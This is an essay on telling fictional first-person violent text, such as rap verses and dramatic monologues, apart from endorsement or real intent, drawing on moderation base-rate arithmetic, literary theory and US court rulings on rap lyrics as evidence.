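# How language models should tell fictional persona speech from endorsement or real intent

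## When the violent "I" in a text is not its author

Persona speech is first-person text whose "I" is not the person who wrote it. Rappers, poets, novelists and players of role-playing games often produce it, and much of it is violent, as when a narrator confesses to a murder, a villain threatens a king or a rapper boasts of a shooting. A few people write similar sentences and mean them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive both kinds of text from users and also write such text on request. The companies that run them have to work out which kind they are looking at. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges this difficulty. It notes that people talk about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and says it tries to train its models to recognise the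 difference.

The *author* is the real person who wrote the text, and the *speaker* is the "I" inside it. If the author made the speaker up, or exaggerated him, the speaker is a *persona*. The author and speaker are usually the same person in a diary and different people in a murder ballad, but the pronoun looks the same in both. Readers can tell the two cases apart by the *frame*, which is whatever marks a text as fiction or performance, such as a title, a genre, a stage name, or a plain statement that this is a song.

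### One verse, four settings

Here is an invented verse to work with:

> Rolled up on the corner with the headlights low,
> Two shots from the window, let the whole block know,
> He was talking on my name, now he don't talk no more,
> I was home before the sirens, kicking shoes off at the door.

People who react to a verse like this tend to confuse four questions. The first is who is speaking. Here the speaker is a man who shot somebody from a car, and he may not exist. The second is whether the author approves of what he did, which is the question of *endorsement*. A crime novelist can despise the killer she narrates, and a teenager can admire him without ever having touched a gun. The third is whether the author did it, and the fourth is whether the author is going to do it, which is the question of *real intent*. The answers can easily differ. For example, an author who took part in a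 shooting at nineteen may regret it and have no plan to repeat it.

Now put the verse in four settings.

- **A.** A user pastes it into a chatbot and asks for better rhymes.
- **B.** A user does the same, but adds the name of a former partner, the time she leaves for work and where she parks.
- **C.** Somebody really did shoot a man on a corner last month. The user's version of the verse has two extra lines, about the gun jamming after the second shot and the bag of oranges the victim dropped. Both details are true, and the police have published neither.
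- **D.** A user asks the model to play a gang boss in a crime story, and the model produces the verse as the gang boss's lines.

Setting A offers almost no evidence about the user. The user wants better rhymes, and a person could want that whether or not they had ever hurt anyone.

The speaker of the verse in setting B is as fictional as he was before, but the extra material describes a living woman's movements. This information doesn't improve the rhymes, and it is relevant to what the author might do next.

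Setting C bears on the past, but the model has no way of noticing this. If the police never published the detail about the oranges, the model has nothing to compare the line with and can't distinguish setting C from setting A with two more lines. Only someone with access to the case file can see what the verse contains. That is one reason the question "did he do it?" has mostly come up in courtrooms, where prosecutors offer rap lyrics as confessions, and much less in chat windows.

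In setting D, no human wrote the verse. The user wrote only the request, so it makes no sense to ask whether "the author" of those four lines fired a gun. One can sensibly ask what the user wants the gang boss for, but the verse alone isn't enough to tell.

### What a system can do about it

A system can respond to the verse in roughly six ways. The model can help with the writing, ask a question ("is this for a track?"), or refuse. Software can flag the conversation, which puts it in a queue for a human to read. The company can ban the user or report them to the police on its own initiative, which is called a *referral*.

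OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes intermediate steps such as warning the user, blocking the reply and stopping the user from sharing the chat, and keeps bans for "a very limited set of circumstances". Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company announced two more steps at the end of October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

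OpenAI says its heavier steps, such as banning an account, begin with automated tools that flag a conversation. These tools include *classifiers*, programs that assign text to a category such as "threat" or "not a threat". Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account, or escalate the case to a closer investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal enforcement decisions. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the user need not have specified a target, a means and a time.

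At any of these steps, the system can raise a *false alarm* by treating fiction as real intent or endorsement, or commit a *miss* by treating real intent as fiction. The harm from each error depends heavily on the step, so one standard of evidence cannot work for all of them.

In setting A, a dangerous user would gain only a better rhyme for "door", so the model needs hardly any reassurance before helping. A needless question takes a harmless songwriter ten seconds to answer, but a needless refusal annoys him by denying him the help he came for, and across millions of users such refusals make the product bad at fiction. Mistakenly helping is more harmful in setting B, because the user could send the woman a polished verse containing her name and her parking spot.

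Human review has its own drawbacks. It exposes private writing to a stranger, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. A wrongful ban takes away an account until an appeal succeeds, but a wrongful referral to law enforcement can lead to time in jail that no appeal to the company can undo. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that one of the company's referrals led to 54 days in custody for a Brazilian farmer whose lawyer denies his guilt.

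Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and p the probability that the author has real intent. Acting does (1 − p) × F harm on average and failing to act does p × M, so acting is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). With invented numbers, if a wasted review does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, review makes sense once p passes about 1 in 1,000. If a wrongful referral does 500 units of harm against the same miss, p has to pass 1 in 3. Nobody can really measure the harm of a death or an arrest like this, but it is hard to dispute that the more a step hurts an innocent person, the surer the company has to be before taking it.

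OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" has no number attached, but American legal standards have approximate ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical paper on predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial, gives the usual approximations: more than 50% for "preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary civil standard, more than 75% for "clear and convincing evidence", and more than 95% for "beyond reasonable doubt". Pollanen offers these as analogies, and they are only analogies here too, since no court sets the standard for a company's review queue. They still give a sense of how sure people normally want to be before they take away someone's freedom.

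### How often a flag is right

The heavy steps run into a problem of arithmetic, which is that people who mean it are rare.

Suppose 10 million people write violent first-person text, and 1 in 100,000 of them has real intent. That proportion is the *base rate*. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people with real intent and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. All of these numbers are invented. They work out like this:

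| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No real intent | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

The detector raises 100,089 flags, of which 90 are correct (about 1 in 1,100) and 99,999 are false alarms. It also misses 10 people. At three minutes a flag, a review team would need about 5,000 hours to find the 90 people it correctly flagged.

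This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible* gives a similar example, in which a 99% accurate test of 100,000 people, one of whom is a future shooter, wrongly flags about 1,000 of the others.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the detector's strength. It is the rate at which people with real intent produce a flag (or a phrase, or a whole verse) divided by the rate for people without it. Here it is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. The base rate, written as odds, is 1 to 99,999. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 90 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,111, which is the result in the table. The flag made real intent about 90 times more likely, but it was still unlikely because the base rate was so low.

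At this base rate, a flag would be right half the time only if the likelihood ratio were about 100,000. A detector that caught 90% of the dangerous writers could then wrongly flag only 9 in every million harmless writers. Pollanen's problem is much easier, because 2% to 5% of the defendants in question are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. By Pollanen's reading of the published evidence, the tools now in use have ratios between 2 and 6, so the ratio of 90 assumed for the invented detector is optimistic.

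The formula applies equally whether a neural network or an experienced detective produces the flag. Rescaling a tool's scores doesn't help either. Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves every likelihood ratio unchanged if it keeps everyone in the same order. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but it also produces more misses.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct can change greatly with the population it is used on. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written essays, gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human essays. When 1% of the essays come from an AI, about 16% of its flags are correct. When AI essays make up a larger share, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. A violence detector that does well on a test set where half the examples are real threats may therefore be nearly useless on ordinary users' song lyrics.

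More evidence also helps if it is the right kind. Suppose a human reviewer reads all 100,089 flagged conversations in context, forwards 90% of the real cases, and wrongly forwards 1% of the others. That leaves 81 real cases among about 1,081, or roughly 1 in 13. Two mediocre filters in a row do far better than one, which is the case for human review. But the reviewer has to make different mistakes from the software. A reviewer who also mistakes gun lyrics for real threats adds very little. Each extra filter also loses some real cases, and here the number missed rises from 10 to 19.

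Setting B is simpler and needs no sophisticated classifier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 5 people with real intent would add a real person's name and routine to a verse like this, and 1 in 20,000 of the others would. That makes 20 dangerous writers and about 500 harmless ones, so about 1 in 26 is dangerous. One person could read all 520 conversations in a few days. A 1 in 26 chance that somebody plans to shoot a particular woman is far from "more likely than not", but it is plainly worth a person's attention. This approach would still miss the 80 dangerous writers who never typed a name.

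Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, but not the number of users or conversations behind them, as Rijo points out.

### A verse that proves nothing

If 5% of harmless writers and 5% of dangerous writers in setting A produce a verse like this one, the 10 million writers include 5 dangerous ones and 499,995 harmless ones who do so. The chance that any one of them has real intent is 1 in 100,000, the same as before anyone read the verse. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the verse is no evidence of intent, however nasty it is.

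Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of an accused person whose favourite colour is blue. A court would ordinarily exclude that fact as irrelevant, since no one can reason from it to guilt. The likelihood ratio expresses this intuition as a number, and scholars have commonly used it to measure the relevance of trial evidence since work by Lempert in 1977, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. University of Dundee's *Quantifying probative value* adds that a ratio far below 1 strongly supports the other side. My guess, which I haven't measured, is that a request for better rhymes might well have a ratio below 1 and so count against real intent, because someone about to shoot a person has little reason to care that "low" and "know" is a tired rhyme.

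*Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* (Pandya, 2025), a handout for law students, distinguishes the probability of the evidence given the fact from the probability of the fact given the evidence. The two are easy to confuse. Even if everyone who planned a shooting wrote violent verse first, almost everyone who writes violent verse could still be harmless. News coverage after an attack, such as a report that the attacker wrote about it for months, supplies the first probability, but a moderator needs to know how likely someone who writes violent verse is to be planning an attack.

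A likelihood ratio of 1 means "no evidence" only when the two explanations being compared are the only ones possible, as Fenton, Berger and colleagues warn in *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value*. In Setting C, the jammed gun and the oranges strongly favor "the author fired the shots" over "the author made it all up", because hardly anyone would invent both details. But the author might have heard the story from someone who was there, or might be a cousin of the gunman, who would also know about the oranges. If the two candidates for author are the gunman and the cousin, the ratio could be close to 1, so the details make pure invention unlikely without showing who fired the shots.

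Pollanen's paper is about policing, but another of its results also matters for rap. In its worked example, a tool counts risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone with enough of them. Two groups have the same share of future offenders, but each marker appears in 15% of the harmless people in the first group and 35% in the second, which the police watch more closely. The tool catches 62.4% of future offenders in both groups, but its likelihood ratio is 56.7 in the first and only 4.2 in the second. At a 3% base rate, 64% of the flags are right in the first group and 11% in the second. These figures come from chosen parameters, not real defendants. A classifier that counts mentions of guns, corners and dead rivals would have the same problem with rap, because harmless writers use all three as stock material.

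## Literary and philosophical accounts of the speaker in a text

Poets wrote in the voices of murderers long before rap existed, and critics have had to explain how readers can tell that the poet isn't confessing. Their favourite example is the *dramatic monologue*, a poem spoken entirely by one invented character, usually to a listener who doesn't reply. The nineteenth-century English poet Robert Browning wrote the two best-known dramatic monologues, both in the voices of killers.

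### Browning's two killers

In Browning's *Porphyria's Lover*, a man sits in a cottage during a storm. Porphyria leaves a party to visit him, lights the fire, lays his head on her shoulder and murmurs that she loves him. He decides that she worships him, winds her hair three times around her throat and strangles her. Then he props her head on his own shoulder and sits with the body all night.

The killer is the only speaker in the sixty lines of Browning's "Porphyria's Lover", so nobody contradicts him. Browning has to get the reader to judge him by his own words alone, and does so by having him claim things he can't know. The killer says his victim felt no pain, then adds that he is "quite sure" of it. He thinks the dead woman's eyes are laughing, and concludes that he has granted her dearest wish. In the last line he remarks that God has not said a word, which suggests he has been expecting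 a response.

In *My Last Duchess*, the Duke of Ferrara shows a visitor a portrait of his late wife and complains about her. She enjoyed a bough of cherries and a white mule, and she thanked people as if their gifts ranked with his nine-hundred-year-old name. "I gave commands; / Then all smiles stopped together," he says, then invites the visitor downstairs and brings up the dowry for his next wife. He believes he has explained what was wrong with the duchess, but his complaints are so petty that most readers side with her.

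Browning also guided readers with text outside the poems themselves. When he reprinted the Porphyria poem in 1842, he put it under the heading "Madhouse Cells", next to a monologue by a religious fanatic. A notice in the same volume described its poems as "so many utterances of so many imaginary persons, not mine". But the magazine that first printed the poem in 1836 had titled it simply "Porphyria", so its readers had only the killer's account to go on.

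Even with all this help, readers disagree in their judgements. The notes to one later edition of the poem describe the murder much as the murderer does, as the act of a man who "seized and preserved the moment of perfect love". The critic Robert Langbaum thought that readers of "My Last Duchess" suspend moral judgement because the Duke's power and confidence attract them. Everett, in *You'll Not Let Me Speak*, finds that this account doesn't work very well, and argues that the reader may take the listener's place instead of the speaker's. Morgan (2020), in *The Angry Woman's Case Against the Mask Lyric*, points to feminist scholars who found that readers' sympathy and judgement vary with their culture and position in society. An author's disapproval is much harder to detect in four lines by an amateur than in these two poems, which are among the most studied in English.

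### Dramatic speakers and implied authors

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, extended the dramatic reading to all poems. They argued that even a short lyric is a speaker's response to a situation, and that readers should attribute its thoughts to that speaker, and to the author "only by an act of biographical inference", if at all. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, says they were partly reacting against the Romantic habit of treating a lyric as an outpouring of the poet's own feelings.

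Wimsatt and Beardsley were discussing how to judge whether a poem is good. They accepted literary biography as a legitimate study in its own right, so they were not claiming that a text never reveals anything about its author. They also distinguished poems from "practical messages", which succeed only if the reader correctly infers what the sender intends. The example verse in setting A, where a user wants better rhymes, is a poem by this standard. If the user in setting B sends his version to his former partner, it is a practical message even though it rhymes, and she has good reason to ask what he intends.

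Wimsatt and Beardsley's "The Intentional Fallacy" sorts evidence about a poem's meaning into three kinds. Public evidence comes from the language itself, including grammar, dictionaries and other literature. Private evidence comes from letters, diaries and conversations about why the poet wrote the poem. Intermediate evidence concerns the author's character and the meanings that words have within the author's circle. In the example verse, any English speaker can work out from public evidence that a man who "don't talk no more" is probably dead. An earlier message in which the user rages about a colleague called Darren is private evidence. If the user's friends call their recording studio "the corner", that is intermediate evidence.

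Wimsatt and Beardsley warned critics against preferring private evidence to public. A moderator judging real intent has to prefer the private evidence, because the furious message about Darren is much stronger evidence of the user's plans than the verse is.

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the critic Wayne Booth added a figure between the speaker and the author. He called it the *implied author*, the person readers imagine from every choice in the work, from the plot to the jokes. The implied author can differ from the speaker, as when a reader of "My Last Duchess" senses someone behind the Duke who finds him monstrous. It can also differ from the real person. Booth's example is the novelist Henry Fielding. A reader who knew only *Jonathan Wild* would imagine a man preoccupied with public corruption, one who knew only *Amelia* would imagine a solemn moraliser, and neither would expect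 the breezy narrator of *Tom Jones*. A single text is a poor guide to its author, even when the author is trying to be sincere.

The speaker of the example verse is the man in the car. The implied author is whoever chose to end with him kicking off his shoes. That ending could be a boast about getting away with it, or a chilling detail from someone who finds the man's calm horrifying, and nothing in the four lines decides between them. Now suppose the user adds a fifth:

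> His mama leaves the porch light on, she don't sleep no more.

Many readers would now imagine a writer who disapproves, though some might hear the gunman gloating. Both groups would be guessing at what the writer endorses, and the line would be little evidence of whether the real author owns a gun.

Booth also describes what can happen when a writer adopts a violent persona and gives readers no help in telling the speaker from the author. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published "The Shortest Way with the Dissenters", a pamphlet in the voice of a fanatical Tory who wants to exterminate Protestants outside the Church of England. Defoe was one of those Protestants and meant to discredit people like his speaker. A pamphleteer recalled the following year that nobody had imagined a Whig, a member of the opposing party, could have written it, and Defoe was put in the pillory.

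Booth doesn't blame the readers. Defoe kept the impersonation consistent, used arguments that real fanatics used, and never hinted at his own position. His readers also knew that people had exterminated heretics before. In Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal", by contrast, the speaker recommends eating children, which no political party wanted, and lists Swift's own proposals only to reject them. Drive-by shootings are real, so the example verse is much closer to Defoe's pamphlet than to Swift's. The more convincing a violent persona is, the harder it is to tell from the text alone that the author doesn't share its views.

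Kindt and Müller complain that Booth presented his readings as observations about the text while relying heavily on outside material. The criticism seems fair, and it strengthens the lesson of the Defoe case, where modern readers can see the irony because they already know who wrote the pamphlet.

### The same words, used differently

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the philosopher John Searle gave a more exact account of what separates a story from a statement. He compared a newspaper report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters around a Dublin garden in 1916. A reporter who asserts something commits herself to its truth. She should also believe it and have evidence for it, and it shouldn't already be obvious to everyone. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments, so she hasn't made a mistake or told a lie if the lieutenant never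 existed.

Searle explains that Murdoch *pretends* to make assertions, without trying to fool anyone. He distinguishes pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service from pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, and says fiction is the second kind of pretending. In a first-person story, the author pretends to be someone else making assertions, as Arthur Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson. On this account, the writer of the example verse pretends to be a gunman reporting what he did last night.

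Searle argues that no feature of the wording can identify a text as fiction. Words in a novel must keep their ordinary meanings, or readers would have to relearn the language to read it. A novelist therefore writes the same kinds of sentences a reporter could. Her intention differs, and shared conventions suspend the usual commitments, but neither the intention nor the conventions are part of the sentences.

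*Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends a rival view, on which making fiction is a distinct speech act, on a par with asserting. The disagreement matters little here, because on both views the difference between fiction and assertion lies in what the author is doing.

*The Logic of Literature* (1957), by the German theorist Käte Hamburger, poses a more serious challenge by arguing that some sentences do show that a text is fiction. Novelists write things like "tomorrow was Christmas", which would sound bizarre in a police report. They also report other people's private thoughts. Searle's own example from Murdoch begins with what the lieutenant was thinking, which a journalist could hardly have known without asking him. But Hamburger exempted first-person narrative, because a narrator who says "I" imitates real testimony, and anybody can report their own thoughts. She and Searle therefore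 agree that in first-person text, the kind at issue here, fictional and factual sentences can look exactly the same.

Searle also pointed out that works of fiction usually contain things that aren't fictional. Sherlock Holmes is invented, but the London he lives in is real. Searle reads the remark about happy and unhappy families that opens *Anna Karenina* as Tolstoy's own assertion. His test is to ask what would count as a mistake. If Holmes takes an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, but he hasn't made one merely because Watson never existed.

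This test separates the two halves of setting B. The user made up the gunman's shoes, so he can't be wrong about them, but he could be mistaken about when his former partner leaves for work. Her name and parking spot refer to the real world, as London does in Conan Doyle's stories.

### Goffman's three roles

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The *animator* physically produces the words. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the wording. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. One person normally fills all three roles, but when an interpreter delivers a politician's speech at a summit, the interpreter is only the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the politician is the principal.

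Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, lists a fourth element from Goffman's account, the *figure*, meaning a character depicted in the talk. In the example verse the figure is the gunman, and he stays the same in settings A to C while the other roles move around him:

| Setting | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the user's own verse | The user | The user | Probably nobody |
| A, a verse copied from someone else's song | The user | The songwriter | Probably nobody |
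| B, with the former partner's details | The user | The user | The user, for the facts about her |
| C, with the unpublished details | The user | The user | Possibly the user, for the facts about the shooting |

In setting D the program is both animator and author, and there may be no principal. The copied verse is a more ordinary problem, and probably a common one. A system that assumes users wrote every lyric they paste will get the author of some lyrics wrong before it considers intent.

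Goffman noticed that "I" can refer to someone the speaker no longer is. When a man recounts what he said many years ago, the "I" in the story is connected to him only by biography. A man who took part in a shooting at nineteen and now regrets it could write the example verse using this kind of "I".

He also described how people switch stances mid-conversation, as a storyteller does when she breaks off to explain who a character is. These switches seem worth a reviewer's attention. For example, a user who stops rhyming, types that his ex gets off work at six, and then returns to the verse has briefly stopped speaking as the gunman.

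The last column of the table is weak because Goffman explains what it means to be a principal but gives no procedure for finding out whether somebody is one. The "probably" and "possibly" in those cells are judgements from outside his theory.

### When the "I" may be the poet after all

Theorists of lyric poetry have objected that most of the accounts above separate the speaker from the author too sharply. Hamburger held that a lyric poem, unlike a novel, is a genuine statement by a real subject, although the reader can't determine whether the poet had the experience it describes. Jonathan Culler, an American critic, developed the objection in *Theory of the Lyric* (2015). He complained that teachers train students to ask of every poem who is speaking and in what situation, as if it were a short novel. He argued that many lyrics make claims about the actual world, and that readers misunderstand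 these poems when they invent a character to take responsibility for the claims.

Loretto, in a student thesis at Leiden University that reads rap lyrics as poetry, borrowed heavily from Culler's method. The method is attractive because a rap verse can mix fiction with the rapper's own views. A rapper might build a verse around an invented shooting and include a line about how long ambulances take to reach his street. That line could well be his own complaint, just as the line about families may be Tolstoy's opinion. A reader who assigns the whole verse to a made-up character misses the part that the rapper meant.

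Writers also blend author and speaker on purpose. Booth notes that Joyce used many details of his own life in *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, and that some readers take the book as straight autobiography while others find ironies Joyce never intended. Robert Lowell wrote about his relatives by name in *Life Studies* (1959), then told an interviewer that he had altered facts but wanted readers to believe they were getting the real Robert Lowell. A stage name doesn't settle whether the speaker is invented, because a person can tell the truth under one.

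### How rap works

People unfamiliar with rap can easily misread its conventions, the most visible of which is the stage name. Jeffery Lamar Williams performs as Young Thug, and listeners expect Young Thug to say things that Williams might not. The law professor Andrew Jensen Kerr (2023) writes that rappers have historically used bravado to build a performed identity separate from their everyday selves. He adds that some subgenres use stock stories of street crime for suspense, much as outlaw country does.

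Another is the boasting contest, in which performers compete to outdo and humiliate each other. The music theorist Kyle Adams told The Baylor Lariat (2023), a student newspaper, that rappers express boasting and battling through metaphorical violence, with the gun standing for the microphone. Searle's paper separates figurative speech, where the words don't carry their literal meaning, from fictional speech, where the author isn't committed to what they say. A rapper who promises to shoot a rival on stage may be serious about winning the contest, but the gun is a metaphor. In the example verse, the gun is literal and the shooting is made up. Neither is a real threat, but a reader has to recognize a different convention in each case.

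*Signifying* makes a speaker's intent even harder to judge. In this Black American tradition, speakers tease, insult and argue indirectly, often by repeating someone else's words with a twist, and expect the audience to catch what they leave unsaid. The scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. built a theory of Black literature on it in *The Signifying Monkey* (1988). A reply to a rival's line can look like a new threat to anyone who hasn't heard that line.

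Stoia, Adams and Drakulich (2018), in *Rap Lyrics as Evidence*, use the term *lyric formulas* for stock topics and phrases that performers share and audiences recognise. Many of these make sense only within a genre. They trace such formulas from the blues through country, rhythm and blues, and rock and roll to present-day rap, and connect the popularity of particular formulas to social conditions at the time. They also mock literal readings by describing opera as a genre full of murders, boasting men and disposable women, even though nobody takes an opera such as *Don Giovanni* for its librettist's confession.

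The opera comparison works well against the assumption that violent words imply a violent author, but it is less convincing as a description of rap. An opera programme has a cast list, and a baritone who plays Don Giovanni doesn't claim to have done what the character did. Rap audiences often want the performer to have lived the life in the songs. Stoia and colleagues open with a remark by the minister Conrad Tillard that a Black man entering the studio has "two people in his head", himself and the thug he feels he has to project. They add that amateurs often copy the formulas of successful artists in the hope of gaining credibility. Kerr similarly describes how exaggeration and persona can create an artificial sense of "realness".

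This demand for authenticity makes a rapper's insistence that his story is true weaker evidence. In most settings, an author's insistence that a story really happened is evidence that it did, but a rapper who has never broken a law has a professional reason to insist on the same thing. An admission that he made it all up could be stronger evidence, at least if he offers it before the police take an interest, because he loses some credibility by making it.

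Stoia and colleagues conclude that listeners should not interpret rap's violent stories literally. That seems right as a starting assumption, but an analysis of lyrics can't establish what any particular performer did. A man who had shot someone from a car would probably rap about it in formulas too, since they are the genre's standard wording. If guilty and innocent performers use a formula equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it is not evidence either way.

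A reader can use the formulas to tell which lines to discount. In the example verse, the slow car, the shots from the window and the rival who talked too much are all standard material. The bag of oranges in setting C isn't, but being unusual doesn't make a detail evidence. The Duke in "My Last Duchess" names a painter and a sculptor, and Browning invented both. The oranges count as evidence only because they match the police file, and even a matching detail can be second-hand, as with the gunman's cousin. Browning may have based "Porphyria's Lover" on a murder that *Blackwood's Magazine* had reported in 1818.

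### When art may count as evidence

In his article on how courts should treat such speech, Kerr distinguishes a song that seems to admit a past killing from one that announces a future one. He explains that people in the United States are free to say they have killed someone, but prosecutors can use the statement against them. The state can punish a directed threat itself, however, because it puts its target in fear. Kerr argues that the Constitution protects good art from being punished as a threat but does little to keep it out of a trial as evidence of another crime.

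Kerr thinks that rap lyrics are nearly always more prejudicial than informative, and he supports laws that restrict their use as evidence. UC Irvine School of Law's *Rap on Trial Legal Guide* (2021), a handbook for defence lawyers, likewise says that lyrics and videos often have little or no value as proof. Where no such law applies, Kerr suggests a compromise for Young Thug and similar artists. Prosecutors could play the whole song but not show the jury excerpts or a lyric sheet, and neither side could call an expert to explain it. He argues that Young Thug's vocals are closer to an instrument than to a statement, so a transcript misrepresents the song.

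The argument about good art is hard to apply outside the music business. Kerr says courts have traditionally let the market decide what is good, but admits that amateurs on the internet have upset this arrangement. Someone typing verses into a chatbot has usually never sold any work, so the market offers no verdict on its quality. A gifted writer can also threaten someone.

The ban on experts also conflicts with Stoia and colleagues, who want courts to learn from music scholarship. Kerr may be right about a singer whose words listeners can barely make out, but for a plain typed verse, Stoia and colleagues have the better case, since someone who doesn't know the formulas can't tell which lines are stock.

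Kerr does not want juries to be given only a lyric sheet, without the voice or beat. A language model that receives typed lyrics is in that position, and often lacks the stage name too. Kerr also observes that young and amateur rappers tend to write more bluntly than skilled ones, which makes their work sound more literal. If he is right, the verses that look most like confessions will often come from beginners.

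### From context to probability

Wording can be evidence that a text is fiction, alongside context. Searle's claim about wording concerns what makes a text fiction, and he never said that wording is useless as a clue. A threat could begin with "once upon a time", but few do. Four lines that rhyme are some evidence that a person is trying to write a song. Context becomes essential when harmless and dangerous writers would plausibly use the same words, as with realistic first-person violence.

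The theories are useful for identifying which context to look for. A reviewer should find out whether the user composed the words or copied them, which people and places in them are real, what genre they belong to, and what the user said when not performing. The theories don't quantify any of this, and neither Searle nor Booth counted how many threats are disguised as stories.

A fictional frame can't rule out real intent, for two reasons. First, the frame may be a lie, as when someone makes a threat in earnest and adds "it's just a song." Goffman noticed a milder version in ordinary conversation, where people use obviously joking innuendo to express opinions they couldn't safely state directly. Second, the frame may be honest. A man can write a genuine short story about a shooting while planning a real one, because calling the story fiction describes only the story.

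A label such as "it's only a song" is therefore more reassuring when dangerous writers use it much less often than harmless ones do. In the earlier invented numbers for setting B, 20 dangerous writers and about 500 harmless ones added a real person's name and routine to a violent verse, so about 1 writer in 26 was dangerous. Suppose that 80% of the harmless writers and 50% of the dangerous ones also use the label. Then 10 of the 410 writers who use it are dangerous, or 1 in 41. The label helps a little, but somebody should still read the conversation. If only 5% of the dangerous writers used the label, the figure would be 1 in 401.

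## Court rulings on rap lyrics offered as confessions

When a verse matches unpublished details of a real shooting, as in setting C, a prosecutor may want a jury to hear it. American judges have ruled on requests like this since at least 1991. The judge decides whether the verse would help the jury more than it would mislead them, and leaves the jury to decide whether it is true.

### The rules a judge applies

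*Art and Evidence* (Campbell and Blaisus, 2026) sets out the federal rules, which most states copy. Campbell is a Philadelphia trial judge who hears murder cases, and Blaisus is a lawyer who once interned for him.

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable. In the terms used earlier, any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. Lyrics can still fail this test. In *United States v. Bey*, prosecutors charged Bey with illegally possessing a gun and offered his rap video to prove "knowledge and absence of mistake". But his knowledge wasn't in dispute. If he had the gun, he was guilty, so the judge ruled the video irrelevant.

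Rule 404(b) forbids prosecutors from using a person's other acts to argue that he has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime. They may use the same acts to prove other things, such as motive, intent, knowledge or identity. Dorf on Law's *The Admissibility of Violent Rap Lyrics* (2006) raises the worry that prosecutors use lyrics to get around the ban. Jurors can still draw the forbidden conclusion when a prosecutor offers lyrics for a permitted purpose.

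That conclusion can be logical, since a man who has been violent before may well be more likely to be violent again. The law forbids it because jurors may give it far too much weight or convict the defendant for being a bad person.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The Supreme Court has defined unfair prejudice as the capacity to lure jurors into finding guilt "on an improper basis". Hurting the defendant isn't enough to make evidence unfair, because all good prosecution evidence does that. Jurors who hear a violent verse could overestimate how strongly it points to guilt, treating a likelihood ratio of 2 as though it were 200, or they could be so disgusted by the author that they stop caring how strong the case is.

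Defendants often also argue that the First Amendment protects their songs, but as Kerr noted, it does little to keep a song out of evidence in a trial for a crime other than the song itself.

### What the lyrics are supposed to prove

A prosecutor could offer the example verse for several purposes, and some of them survive even if the author made the whole story up:

| Purpose | The argument from the verse | Does it fail if the story is invented? |
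|---|---|---|
| Confession | The author shot a man from a car | Yes |
| Motive or intent | He wanted to silence someone who was talking about him | Usually |
| Knowledge | He knows how people carry out drive-by shootings | No |
| Gang membership | He belongs to a group that fights over that corner | Not necessarily |
| Character | He is the sort of man who shoots people | The law forbids the argument either way |

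Courts sometimes admit a rap video for a narrow purpose that doesn't require interpreting the lyrics. In *United States v. Dore*, a rap video showed the defendant driving a Mercedes that robbers later used. The judge let the jury see it as evidence that he had access to the car.

### Foster and the biggest dope dealer

*United States v. Foster* (1991), which scholars usually treat as the first rap-lyrics case, concerned whether Foster knew he was carrying drugs. He was carrying a suitcase through Chicago's Union Station when it burst open and spilled white powder in front of two federal drug agents. His luggage held a kilogram of cocaine, a five-gallon can of PCP, and a notebook with a verse whose speaker calls himself "the biggest Dope Dealer". Foster said that the suitcase wasn't his and that he didn't know what was in it.

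The trial judge told the jury that the verse didn't establish that Foster was the biggest dope dealer, and that they could use it only to decide what he knew and intended. The appeal court approved, reasoning that Foster's familiarity with drug code words made it more probable that he knew what he was carrying.

When Foster objected that the verse was fiction, the court replied that nobody was offering it as fact. It would be absurd to use *The Godfather* to prove that its author, Mario Puzo, was a mafia don, but not to show that he knew how a crime family works.

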